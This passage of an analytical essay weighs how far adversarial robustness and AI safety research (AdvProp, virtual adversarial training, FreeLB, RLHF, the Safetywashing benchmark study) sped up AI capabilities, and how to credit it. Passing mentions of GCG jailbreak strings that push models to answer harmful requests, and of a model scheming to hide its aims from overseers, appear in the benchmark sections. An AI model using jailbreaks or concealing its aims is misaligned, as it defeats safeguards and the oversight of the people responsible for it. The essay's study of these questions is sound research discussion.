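| RandAugment | Accuracy | +1.3 |
| AdvProp | Accuracy, by means of attacks | +0.4 |
| Uniform noise in a patch | Robustness | −0.6 |
| Gaussian noise over the whole image | Robustness | −2.0 |
| Adversarial and clean images in the same layers | Robustness | −3.2 |

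Each figure is relative to the team's own baseline, and the baselines range from 76.1% to 76.7%, so differences of a few tenths of a point between methods mean little. AugMix also trained for 180 passes through the data, which may account for some of its gain. Still, AugMix was the only method designed for robustness that improved clean accuracy, and it used operations from a method designed for accuracy. Mixup, which was designed for both, did about as well as AugMix.

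Cubuk and Zoph's team trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with many random subsets of RandAugment's 14 operations and measured how much each operation changed accuracy on average. Rotation raised accuracy by 1.3 points, shearing in either direction by 0.9, and shifting in either direction by 0.4. Changes to contrast, colour and brightness had no measurable benefit, and reducing the number of colours lowered it by 0.3 points. The most useful operations were therefore the geometric distortions that engineers had used on handwriting since about 1990. RandAugment's main contribution was a way to choose their strength with little compute, which matters because the best strength rises with the size of the network.

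This result comes from one small network and one dataset, and the gains from single operations aren't simply additive. But it makes it unlikely that robustness research was responsible for most of the accuracy gained from image augmentation in these years.

### From attacks on unlabelled images to ordinary augmentation

Robustness research may have had more influence on semi-supervised learning, where a network learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, found a way to attack a network on images whose correct labels nobody knows. Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct label. Virtual adversarial training instead looks for the change r that most alters the network's own prediction:

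r* = the r, with ‖r‖ ≤ ε, that maximizes D[ p(x), p(x + r) ]

Here p(x) is the network's prediction for image x, and D measures how different two predictions are. Training penalizes D[ p(x), p(x + r*) ]. If the network predicts that an unlabelled photograph is probably a stop sign, training pushes it to keep that prediction after the most disruptive small change.

The one-line attack recipe from 2014 doesn't work here. When r is zero, the two predictions are identical and D is at its minimum, so its slope is zero in every direction and can't be used to choose a direction for r. Miyato and his team instead used the power method, a standard numerical technique, to find the direction in which D curves upwards fastest. The whole procedure takes at most three times as much computing as ordinary training.

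Miyato and colleagues developed virtual adversarial training to prevent overfitting, but they credited robustness research. They cited Bishop and others on random noise, and early papers on adversarial examples, including one by Goodfellow and colleagues, on why such noise isn't enough. Their method gave the best semi-supervised results of the time on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

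Mainstream researchers were already training networks to give stable outputs under random perturbations. Bachman and colleagues did so in 2014, with and without labels, and Miyato and colleagues called their own method similar in philosophy. Robustness research contributed the idea of perturbing in the worst direction instead of a random one.

Two years later, *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) listed adversarial noise, Gaussian noise and dropout as the usual ways of disturbing a network's input or internal values. Its method, UDA, replaced them all with the best augmentation methods from supervised learning. It used RandAugment for images and back-translation for text, which turns an English sentence into French and back to get a paraphrase.

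"Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training" (UDA) argued that a small perturbation only teaches the network about images very close to the original. A rotated and darkened stop sign is much further from the original but is still a stop sign, so training on such changes lets the network carry a label over to many more unlabelled photographs. With 250 labelled images, UDA's error on CIFAR-10 was 5.43%. With 20 labelled film reviews, its error in classifying reviews as positive or negative was 4.20%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which had trained on 25,000. With a tenth of ImageNet's labels, it raised accuracy from 58.84% to 68.78%.

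UDA did keep one detail that it credits to virtual adversarial training. It treats the prediction for the original image as a fixed target, so that training moves only the prediction for the altered one. It also cites that work, among others, for the benefit of pushing the network towards confident predictions. *FixMatch* (2020) then simplified the approach. The network labels a weakly altered image and is trained to give a strongly altered version the same label. The paper attributes its novelty mainly to combining two existing ideas and to using separate weak and strong augmentation, neither of which requires an attack.

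Robustness research therefore contributed the lead that virtual adversarial training had over random noise here between 2017 and 2019 (or slightly longer, counting an earlier version), plus any benefit UDA got from the method's technical details. The contribution could be larger if UDA's inventors had needed the success of virtual adversarial training to take consistency seriously, but that seems unlikely because several groups were already getting good results with random perturbations and ordinary image augmentation. People did move between the fields here too. MixMatch, another semi-supervised method from 2019, has Ian Goodfellow and Nicholas Carlini among its authors, both well known for their work on adversarial examples.

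### Noise on words

The path from attacks to ordinary training methods is more direct in language. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) instead perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. It used both adversarial and virtual adversarial training, and reported the best results at the time on several tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The team knew of no earlier work that had used either method to improve a text model.

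*FreeLB* (2019) applied the idea to the much larger language models of its time. It explicitly set security aside to study generalization. It built on a standard multi-step attack and "free" adversarial training, both products of robustness research. "Free" training makes the attack require less computation by reusing work that training already does. FreeLB achieved the best results to date on several tests of language understanding. Unlike image classifiers, language models seemed to gain both robustness and accuracy from adversarial training, as earlier groups had also noticed.

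FreeLB probably owes more to robustness research than any other method in the comparison, since it consists almost entirely of that field's tools. RandAugment could replace most of AdvProp's gain, but text had no equally good general-purpose augmentation method. Back-translation needs a translation system and can lose the word that determines a sentence's topic. Random noise on the same embeddings would be a better comparison for FreeLB, and it takes almost no extra compute.

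The method that takes less compute became well known four years later. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the embeddings while training language models to follow instructions. When they trained LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on a set of instructions and answers called Alpaca, the noise raised its AlpacaEval score from 29.79% to 64.69%. With three more modern instruction datasets, the improvement was 8% to 10%. A version of the model that had already been through RLHF also improved.

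AlpacaEval has a judge model compare each answer with one from a reference system, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. A gain of 35 points therefore doesn't mean the model solved 35% more problems. Anything that makes answers more appealing to the judge, including a change in length or style, can raise the score. The much smaller gains on the newer datasets also suggest that noise partly made up for weaknesses in the Alpaca dataset.

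NEFTune is linked to robustness research through its last author, Tom Goldstein, who also co-wrote FreeLB and the paper on "free" adversarial training. His group's years of adding adversarial noise to embeddings could plausibly have led it to try random noise, but nobody needed that history to think of the idea. Sietsma and Dow had tested random noise on inputs in 1991, and embeddings are the obvious place to add it in a language model.

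Mainstream researchers had little time to try random noise in instruction training before NEFTune came out in October 2023. Alpaca had appeared only that March, and LLaMA-2 in July. The fact that they hadn't used the idea earlier is therefore little evidence that it wasn't obvious, or of how long the field would otherwise have waited. If another group would have tried it within a year, robustness research brought the gain forward by at most a year. The gain was large on one test, but how much it improved actual ability is uncertain.

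### When training data is scarce

Noise and augmentation help most when there are few training examples. RandAugment raised one network's accuracy from 82.0% to 85.3% with 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, but only from 94.9% to 95.8% with the full training set. The best distortion strength was lower for smaller training sets. Scarcity may also help explain the gains from adversarial perturbations in *Shapes are not enough* (2026) and in the 2025 work on bird sounds. Such gains are weaker evidence for crediting robustness research than they look, because an adversarial method that beats plain training by one point on a small dataset may add nothing for somebody who would otherwise have used ordinary augmentation such as RandAugment.

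## Whether a gain that would have come later anyway still matters

Other people would probably have found something like AdvProp or FreeLB eventually, so robustness research usually deserves credit, at most, for making the gain come sooner. The debate over how much that matters has mainly been about RLHF, which had far larger commercial effects than any method of altering images.

Paul Christiano led early RLHF work at OpenAI and defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). A commenter objected that if others would have done the work anyway, it must have been neutral for the world. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner.

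The same is true of harmful effects, so the dispute is about how much time safety research has taken away and what that time was worth.

### Why the total might be small

In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the language model to score well with the second model. Christiano thought RLHF had so far added little to the commercial value of AI, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. As RLHF became more important, it became "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would do it.

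In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his part in RLHF and early language-model training from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called both figures wild guesses, but they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

In an earlier exchange with Dan Hendrycks, he named robustness and RLHF as the salient examples of safety work that also makes AI more useful, and gave a broader estimate. He guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or at most about five weeks over ten years.

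The estimate starts with Christiano's guess that 10% more people trying to advance capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%. One reason is that newcomers often do what somebody else was about to do. The other is that progress depends heavily on computing power, which extra researchers don't supply. Safety researchers should add less than 3% because they are aiming at something else.

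Some of these assumptions fit image augmentation better than others. Crowding matters less when safety researchers try things nobody else is trying. The hundredth person to try a new combination of rotations adds little, but the first to train a large network on photographs altered to fool it might add more. The assumption about computing power fits better, since a larger network matched AdvProp's best ImageNet score without training on such photographs. The assumption that safety researchers are aiming at something else fits badly, because AdvProp's inventors wanted accuracy and some of AugMix's designers had also designed AutoAugment.

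A reply to one of Christiano's critics turned the comparison into a formula. The harm from spillover, as a share of the good that safety research does, is roughly

A × B × C

Here A is safety researchers' share of all AI researchers. B is how much they speed up capabilities, as a fraction of how much they would if they tried. C is how many months of faster safety research make up for one month of faster capabilities. If A is 10%, B is 10% and C is 10, the harm is 10% of the benefit, and lowering A to 1% reduces the harm to 1% of the benefit.

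The reply identified B as the main disagreement, because many people in the safety community seem to put it near 100%. At that value, with A at 10% and C at 10, the harm would equal the benefit. For adversarial robustness in vision, B is probably low on average, but one or two successful techniques could account for most of the acceleration. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn the general estimate.

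Hendrycks and Christiano also disagreed about how to weigh safety progress against capabilities progress. Christiano would rather have ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities than one unit of safety and none of capabilities. If a unit of capabilities does as much harm as X units of safety do good, the first option is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so Christiano's preference is right whenever X is below nine. Hendrycks agreed that the goal was a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but wanted researchers to aim for minimal capabilities spillover as a working rule, because he thought competition and motivated reasoning would distort case-by-case estimates. Christiano replied that the question ought to be quantitative, and that he hadn't seen a reasonable rough calculation that supported so much emphasis on spillover.

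### How quickly others would notice

Hendrycks also argued that if adversarial robustness research ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then work on something else.

This implies that safety researchers are easy to replace once everybody knows that a technique raises accuracy. But somebody has to show that it works first. If a robustness researcher does, robustness research gets credit for the gain over the time others would have needed to discover it. If they would have needed five years instead of one, the credit is five times as large.

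Other researchers might well have needed five years to find the same gain. Until AdvProp, adversarial training seemed to lower accuracy on ImageNet, so people trying to raise accuracy had little reason to use it. Even after AdvProp, adversarial training wasn't clearly the best way to improve accuracy, because RandAugment did almost as well with much less computing power.

The flood-in argument is also hard to reconcile with Hendrycks's view of RLHF. He blamed an alignment team's work on InstructGPT for bringing ChatGPT forward a long way, which made Google more competitive and drew many billions of dollars into AI. If capabilities researchers rush into whatever works, they should soon have reached RLHF on their own, and the team can't have brought ChatGPT forward by much. Both claims can be right only if people notice some kinds of progress much faster than others.

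That is plausible, because ImageNet accuracy is a public number that many laboratories compete to raise, whereas the usefulness of a chatbot is harder to score. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, that followed instructions better. If a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old (Fortune, 2022). OpenAI presented InstructGPT as progress on alignment. An early reaction, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, also recommended it to people who cared only about capabilities, because it performed as well as a model with about 100 times as many weights. So at least one outsider saw its value soon after publication, but that doesn't show that anyone would have built it without the alignment team.

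Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an example of developers being slow to notice an opportunity. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he recalls that outside developers had access to the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before OpenAI released the chatbot. OpenAI kept urging them to build something people could talk to, but nobody quite did. A commenter on the transcript pointed out that OpenAI had long prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots, so some developers may have seen the opportunity but not been allowed to pursue it.

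*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that research isn't an efficient market. Few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to others for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning. According to Conjecture, this took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon. One reply was that the method became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay made almost no difference.

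### The argument over ChatGPT

In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed that RLHF would have been developed anyway. He pointed out that well over a year had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF. Anthropic had, but Habryka didn't count it because many of the same people worked there. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited RLHF with at least half of that.

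Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use, and much better than people expected language models to be. He thought people would have discovered how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and that a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had almost the same effect. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and he had seen only modest differences between them. He also believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he expected that Schulman would have found RLHF or something equally good without the alignment team. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety, so this was weak evidence about what everybody else would have done.

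Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, seemed to provide a test. Outsiders believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and its behaviour was erratic enough that Habryka called it economically unviable. Others blamed careless training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Another commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to help it avoid bad ones. In that case, tests on ordinary tasks would understate RLHF's commercial value, because a company also has to worry about users who try to make its chatbot misbehave. RLHF's main contribution would then be more like robustness than like clean accuracy.

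The two came closer once they put numbers on the dispute. Habryka estimated total annual investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building general AI and expected competition between Microsoft and Google to add to the effect.

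These figures are for the release of ChatGPT. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's estimate, its share is four to eight weeks, before any discount for others developing it later anyway. Christiano thought that discount was very large. He wanted to ask how much investment had moved forward, and by how long.

Habryka also noticed that people who played down the harm of RLHF by saying others would have developed it anyway had sometimes claimed that their own work on it made a real difference. If others would have developed it soon afterward, the safety benefit of that work was small as well as the harm. Christiano answered that the benefit and the harm fell in different years. He argued that starting early let safety researchers move on to the next problem while RLHF had little commercial importance, and that others would have developed it by the time it became commercially important. In the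 formula for counterfactual contribution, the capability gain is close to zero in the years before anybody uses the technique in a product.

### When an early gain compounds

Conjecture also argued that early gains grow, because progress often looks exponential until a line of research runs out. A small gain at the start therefore has large effects later and could make a catastrophe happen much sooner.

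Suppose capability doubles every year and will reach a dangerous level in ten years, after growing about a thousandfold. A new technique raises capability by 1.3% today, which is a week's worth of growth. If later progress builds on it, the gap between capability with the technique and capability without it will be about a thousand times as large after ten years as it is today. But capability still reaches the dangerous level only a week early, because the technique added only a week's growth.

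Faster-than-exponential growth gives the same result, as long as the pace of progress depends only on the level already reached. The lead changes only if something else changes the pace:

| What follows the one-week lead | How much earlier the dangerous level arrives |
|---|---|
| Others find the technique within a year, and nobody has built on it | 0 days |
| Half the lead is lost because other inputs, such as chips, arrive on their own schedule | 3.5 days |
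| All later progress builds on the lead | 7 days |
| The same, and research also runs 1% faster for one year | About 11 days |
| The same, and research also runs 1% faster for ten years | About 43 days |

Ordinary compounding preserves a lead but doesn't lengthen it. A technique lengthens the lead only if it speeds up research itself, for instance by attracting money or giving researchers better tools. ChatGPT probably attracted money, but an extra half a point on ImageNet is much less likely to have done so. One critic noted that the "small" early gain in Conjecture's illustrative graph equaled a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. In the ten-year example, that would be three to five years of progress from a single contribution.

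Conjecture also objected that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher dismisses their own. This is a good reply to Christiano's guess about his personal effect. If 100 people each brought powerful AI forward by four days and the effects simply added, the total would be more than a year. It is a weaker reply to the estimate of less than 1%, which already covers all safety researchers and assumes that none of them tries to avoid spillover.

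Christiano also thought that some of the lost time comes back. If people hold off on RLHF, they build up an "overhang" of capability that is within easy reach but unused, and progress is faster and more abrupt when they discover it. In his example, making AI look a year more advanced today brings powerful AI forward by only half a year, because investment, chips and training new people also take time. The world then has a year less at today's level and half a year more at more advanced levels. If time at those later levels is twice as valuable for safety work, the gain and loss cancel out. Even so, he thought that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3.

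Conjecture answered that using up an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner. For image augmentation, the overhang argument is weak either way, because a network that labels photographs slightly better than expected is unlikely to cause a sudden jump in investment or provide a useful early warning.

### How much the safety community caused

By 2026 the argument had widened from single techniques to the whole safety community. Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers had played a major part in advancing AI over the previous decade. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, people who described their work as alignment first scaled up language models and then added RLHF. Geoffrey Irving, for example, started a larger team at OpenAI to train language models on human feedback. He then moved to DeepMind, where he helped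 start its first large language model in 2020 and later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Ngo quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

This matters for counterfactual credit because the laboratories most likely to have developed RLHF if OpenAI's alignment team had not also employed alignment researchers, many of whom justified their work by saying somebody else would do it if they didn't. Each team may have contributed little by the but-for test even if the community as a whole may have contributed a lot, as in the example of the ten people with copies of GPT-2. Ngo called the launch of ChatGPT a colossal coordination failure for this reason.

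Ngo rejected Christiano's view that imitation would have worked almost as well. He cited OpenAI's report that its labellers preferred the answers of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. This is strong evidence that training models to follow instructions helps, but it counts against imitation in particular only if the larger model had already been trained by imitation, which is how Ngo reads the comparison. Other groups were training models to follow instructions without reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the field had some kind of substitute.

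Ngo was also suspicious of overhang arguments. People who want to speed up one input to AI tend to assume that another will hold progress back, but safety researchers have found reasons to speed up nearly every input. He accused people in AI companies of motivated reasoning about what would have happened without their work. Since no one can observe a counterfactual, it is easy to choose a convenient one. This is a reason to give less weight to researchers' guesses about their own influence, including Christiano's, and more to evidence such as the dates of rival papers.

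Much of Ngo's case, however, concerns deliberate scaling rather than spillover in the usual sense. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, led the scaling of GPT-3 partly on the argument that safety research needed stronger models. Christiano had already said that safety-minded people probably accelerated AI most by training GPT-3, and that they had done so deliberately. Someone could accept everything Ngo says about scaling and still think the accidental capability gains from robustness research were tiny.

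Others in the recent debate doubt that the past is a good guide to the future. When few people in machine learning took general AI seriously, safety researchers made up a large share of those who did, and could have an outsized influence on the companies trying to build it. Now that many people take it seriously, one more safety researcher should speed up AI progress much less. Ngo complained that people who set out to favour alignment over capabilities had so often done the opposite, but he was not confident that accelerating AI had been bad for the world.

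### What carries over to image augmentation

RLHF and image augmentation raise the same problem. In the RLHF dispute, imitation of good answers is the alternative that might have produced the gain anyway, as RandAugment is for AdvProp. In both fields, it is doubtful that other groups worked independently.

RLHF and AdvProp also show that developing a method early can be worth little until models grow. Christiano thought the best argument against the value of his RLHF work was that most of the follow-up research worked poorly on models as weak as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited. AdvProp likewise did little for small networks, so a team that had perfected it when all networks were small would have gained almost no accuracy from its head start.

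RLHF would have been much harder to rediscover than mixup or Cutout. To develop RLHF for language models, a laboratory needed a large model, people to rate its answers, and software that OpenAI's team spent years building. Few organizations had all of these. Anybody with a modest computer could try blending two photographs (mixup) or covering part of one (Cutout) and see within days whether accuracy on CIFAR-10 had gone up. This is probably why mixup and Cutout had rivals within weeks, while Habryka could find no independent RLHF team. AdvProp is somewhere in between, because it takes only a small change to the network but far more computing power than ordinary training.

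Bringing RLHF forward could also speed up later research, because it became part of a product that attracted money and competitors. The augmentation methods mostly raised scores by a point or less, so having them early probably changed little else.

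## Whether motivation or effect should decide what counts as spillover

To estimate how much safety research has sped up AI, we have to decide which capability gains to count. Suppose a team protecting a stop-sign network from attack and a team that cares only about accuracy both find the same trick for raising clean accuracy. The trick speeds up AI by the same amount whichever team publishes it. The two teams did the same thing if we classify research by its effect, but if we classify it by motivation, only the first team did safety research, so only its gain can be a spillover from safety.

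### Measuring safety and capability together

Hendrycks and Mazeika want effects to decide what counts as spillover. They imagine a researcher who starts with model A and wants to raise its score on a safety test. Models B and C both score higher than A, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C is more capable. They consider B a clear improvement and C a doubtful one, because C may be no safer than we would expect from any model of its ability.

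To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that among ordinary networks, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with two extra points on the safety test.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Safety score | Safety score expected at that accuracy | Safety beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| C | 84 | 58 | 58 | 0 |

B and C have the same safety score, but anyone could have reached C's score by making the network more accurate in the usual way.

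Their real example is anomaly detection, in which a network must detect inputs unlike its training data. Networks that label ImageNet photographs more accurately also tend to be better at this, so an ordinary gain in accuracy can look like safety progress. But extending the trend to perfect accuracy gives a detection score of only about 88%, where guessing scores 50%, so better accuracy alone won't solve the problem.

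Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both its safety goal and a standard test of general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy. The published figures for AugMix allow this. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the cut-down version of AutoAugment improved the corruption score by about 7 points for each point of clean accuracy it gained, and AugMix by about 8. By this ratio, a method designed for robustness barely beat one designed for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, AutoAugment gained about 8 points of robustness per point of accuracy, and AugMix gained 55. AugMix resembles model B on one dataset and model C on the other. The ratio also becomes unstable when the accuracy gain is close to zero, so it is safer to report both changes than to divide one by the other.

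This approach gives little weight to good intentions. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider research teams that believe they have the purest motives and should therefore race to build powerful AI first. They argue that such a team can't count on keeping a large lead over the whole field, and that extra resources for safety research might reduce the risk more.

Hendrycks took the same position in his exchange with Christiano. He argued that experimental results should inform what counts as safety work, because people are bad at predicting how deep learning will behave. One drawback is that the classification then depends on when it is made. Adversarial training on ImageNet looked like pure safety work until late 2019, when AdvProp used it to raise accuracy. That result weakened the case for calling the earlier research free of spillover, even though the research itself hadn't changed.

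### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, extended this approach to the tests themselves in *Safetywashing* (2024). They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. They criticize "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Such a paper may be only "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like ordinary capabilities research.

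Their alternative is to check whether more capable models also score higher on a given safety test. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and spread. They then combined the results into a single capability score:

capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on test j, and wⱼ is that test's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, chooses the weights that spread the models' combined scores out as much as possible. This single score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. For vision, the team used ImageNet accuracy.

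They then ranked the models by capability and by safety score, and computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. For example, suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%.

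Tests that all go by the name of adversarial robustness gave very different results:

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that networks find difficult | 97.9% |
| Gradient attacks on ImageNet | Small pixel changes computed to cause errors | −41.8% |
| ANLI | Language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
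| GCG jailbreaks | Computed strings of text that push a model to answer harmful requests | −28.4% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ANLI's correlation with capability is the same as the correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. ImageNet-A and ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models, but by 2024 they mostly measured general capability.

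The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A network is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy among language models, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. In the simplest case, the Brier score adds together two quantities:

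(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Here c is the network's confidence, a is how often it is right, and lower scores are better. A network that is 70% sure and right 70% of the time scores 0 + 0.21. One that is 99% sure and right 99% of the time scores about 0 + 0.01. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate network gets a much better score. A researcher could therefore report progress in calibration after improving only accuracy.

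### Why a correlation isn't a technique's effect

These correlations describe differences among existing models. They don't show how a particular technique changes a network. For example, AdvProp trains on gradient attacks and raised accuracy, even though resistance to such attacks correlates negatively with accuracy.

Suppose a technique adds ten points of robustness to any network and doesn't change its accuracy. Robustness and accuracy will rise together across models if laboratories apply it mainly to their newest and most accurate networks, but the correlation could be negative if they apply it mainly to small ones. The −41.8% figure has a similar problem, because it comes from 63 networks that were all adversarially trained. Training against stronger attacks usually makes a network more robust and less accurate, so differences in attack strength could explain at least part of the correlation.

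In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the results of the paper *Safetywashing*, a reader objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. Somebody could also lower a test's correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the paper's co-authors agreed that the correlations don't show causation and depend on the choice of models. The co-author thought the method made most sense for models built with the same techniques, and saw correlations as a starting point for asking which safety problems would remain as models grew.

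Later work confirms that the choice of models matters. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety tests for AI agents. Two of the tests seemed to conflict when seven models were compared, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. When seven of the 18 were drawn at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Among models from the same developer, the correlations between capability and safety were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero.

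Wang and colleagues also found a test that a model could do well on without understanding anything. It asks whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of them are unsafe. Its headline measure, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. If π is the share of unsafe records, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 ≈ 0.69

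Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. Judging research by its effect improves on judging it by motive only if the test measures the effect properly.

In a larger comparison, Desai, Truong and colleagues gave 56 tests to 53 models (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026). Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind, though the correlations were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one question from a widely used bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on the test correlates more strongly with reasoning ability than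 with other measures of bias. Desai and colleagues don't claim to explain what causes these patterns.

Researchers can measure a technique's effect by training the same network with and without it, using the same data and computing power, and testing both versions for safety and capability. Some recent safety studies come close to this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models before and after extra training. Changes in capability correlated only weakly with changes in four kinds of bad behaviour (at most 0.27 in size). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tests fixes for ten alignment failures and checks that models retain their mathematical ability, college-level knowledge and ability to follow instructions.

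However, both studies measured capability to detect losses. The first warning in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* comes when capability falls by more than five points, and the other study checks whether capability is preserved. Someone worried about spillover would use the same measurements to look for gains, and would want to detect changes much smaller than five points, since AdvProp contributed less than one point in total.

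Even perfect measurements wouldn't settle what counts as safety. Reducing a language model's false statements makes it more reliable for users, but it might also make the model better at scheming, or hiding its real aims from the people in charge of it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) raises the question of how often this happens. Even if they accepted the same measurements, people who mainly want trustworthy assistants and people who mainly fear losing control of AI could disagree about whether the change was good.

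### The case for motivation

A team's aim helps predict what it will do next. After finding the stop-sign trick, a team working on attacks will probably go back to attacks, while a team working on accuracy will probably try the trick on larger networks and combine it with other tricks. The same result could therefore lead to more capability progress if the accuracy team finds it.

Anyone can use a published method, and they may have different aims from the people who developed it. According to Ren and colleagues, early researchers on corrupted images proposed robustness measures that controlled for general capability, but later researchers drifted towards measures that correlated more closely with capability. The early researchers' aims were therefore a poor guide to what the field did later.

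Motivation also matters for responsibility, since we usually blame people more for harm they set out to cause than for harm they tried to avoid. Some writers on AI safety object chiefly to people who advance capabilities on purpose, and ask them to stop. These writers exempt alignment researchers who occasionally speed up AI as a regretted side effect of useful work. One reader replied that hardly anyone would think the request applied to them, because everyone would claim the exemption. Another pointed out that many people openly consider faster AI progress good, so they wouldn't claim to regret it.

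The exemption still depends on people describing their own motives honestly, which is difficult even for those who try. Nothing in mixup shows whether its inventors cared more about generalization or about attacks. Some of the same people worked on both AutoAugment, which was designed for accuracy, and AugMix, which was designed for robustness.

Researchers write their papers after they know the results. They can present a defence that fails against attacks but raises clean accuracy as work on generalization, or an augmentation method that adds little accuracy as work on robustness. A paper's introduction is therefore weak evidence of what the team originally wanted. A grant proposal, a dated plan or a record of which test the team ran first would be better evidence.

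Companies and researchers can also benefit from describing their work as safety research. Ren and colleagues note that companies can improve their image by presenting capability gains as safety progress, particularly under pressure from regulators or the public. Researchers who want money from safety funders have a similar reason to emphasize safety. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* summarizes the incentives for people and organizations to choose projects that advance both capabilities and alignment, and is written partly for people who work on capabilities. People can be sincere in choosing such projects, but if everyone involved gains from claiming a safety motive, outsiders can learn little from the claim.

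### Effects that researchers could have foreseen

A middle position is to hold researchers responsible for the capability gains they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they intended them. Unlike judging by motive, this holds a team responsible for obvious side effects, but it doesn't blame the team for surprises, as judging by results alone would.

Moral philosophers usually trace a related idea, the doctrine of double effect, to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The standard form of the doctrine allows an act with a foreseen bad effect under four conditions. The act must be permissible in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means of achieving the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the bad. The doctrine may allow a pilot to bomb a weapons factory knowing that some civilians nearby will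 die, but not to bomb civilians in order to break the enemy's morale.

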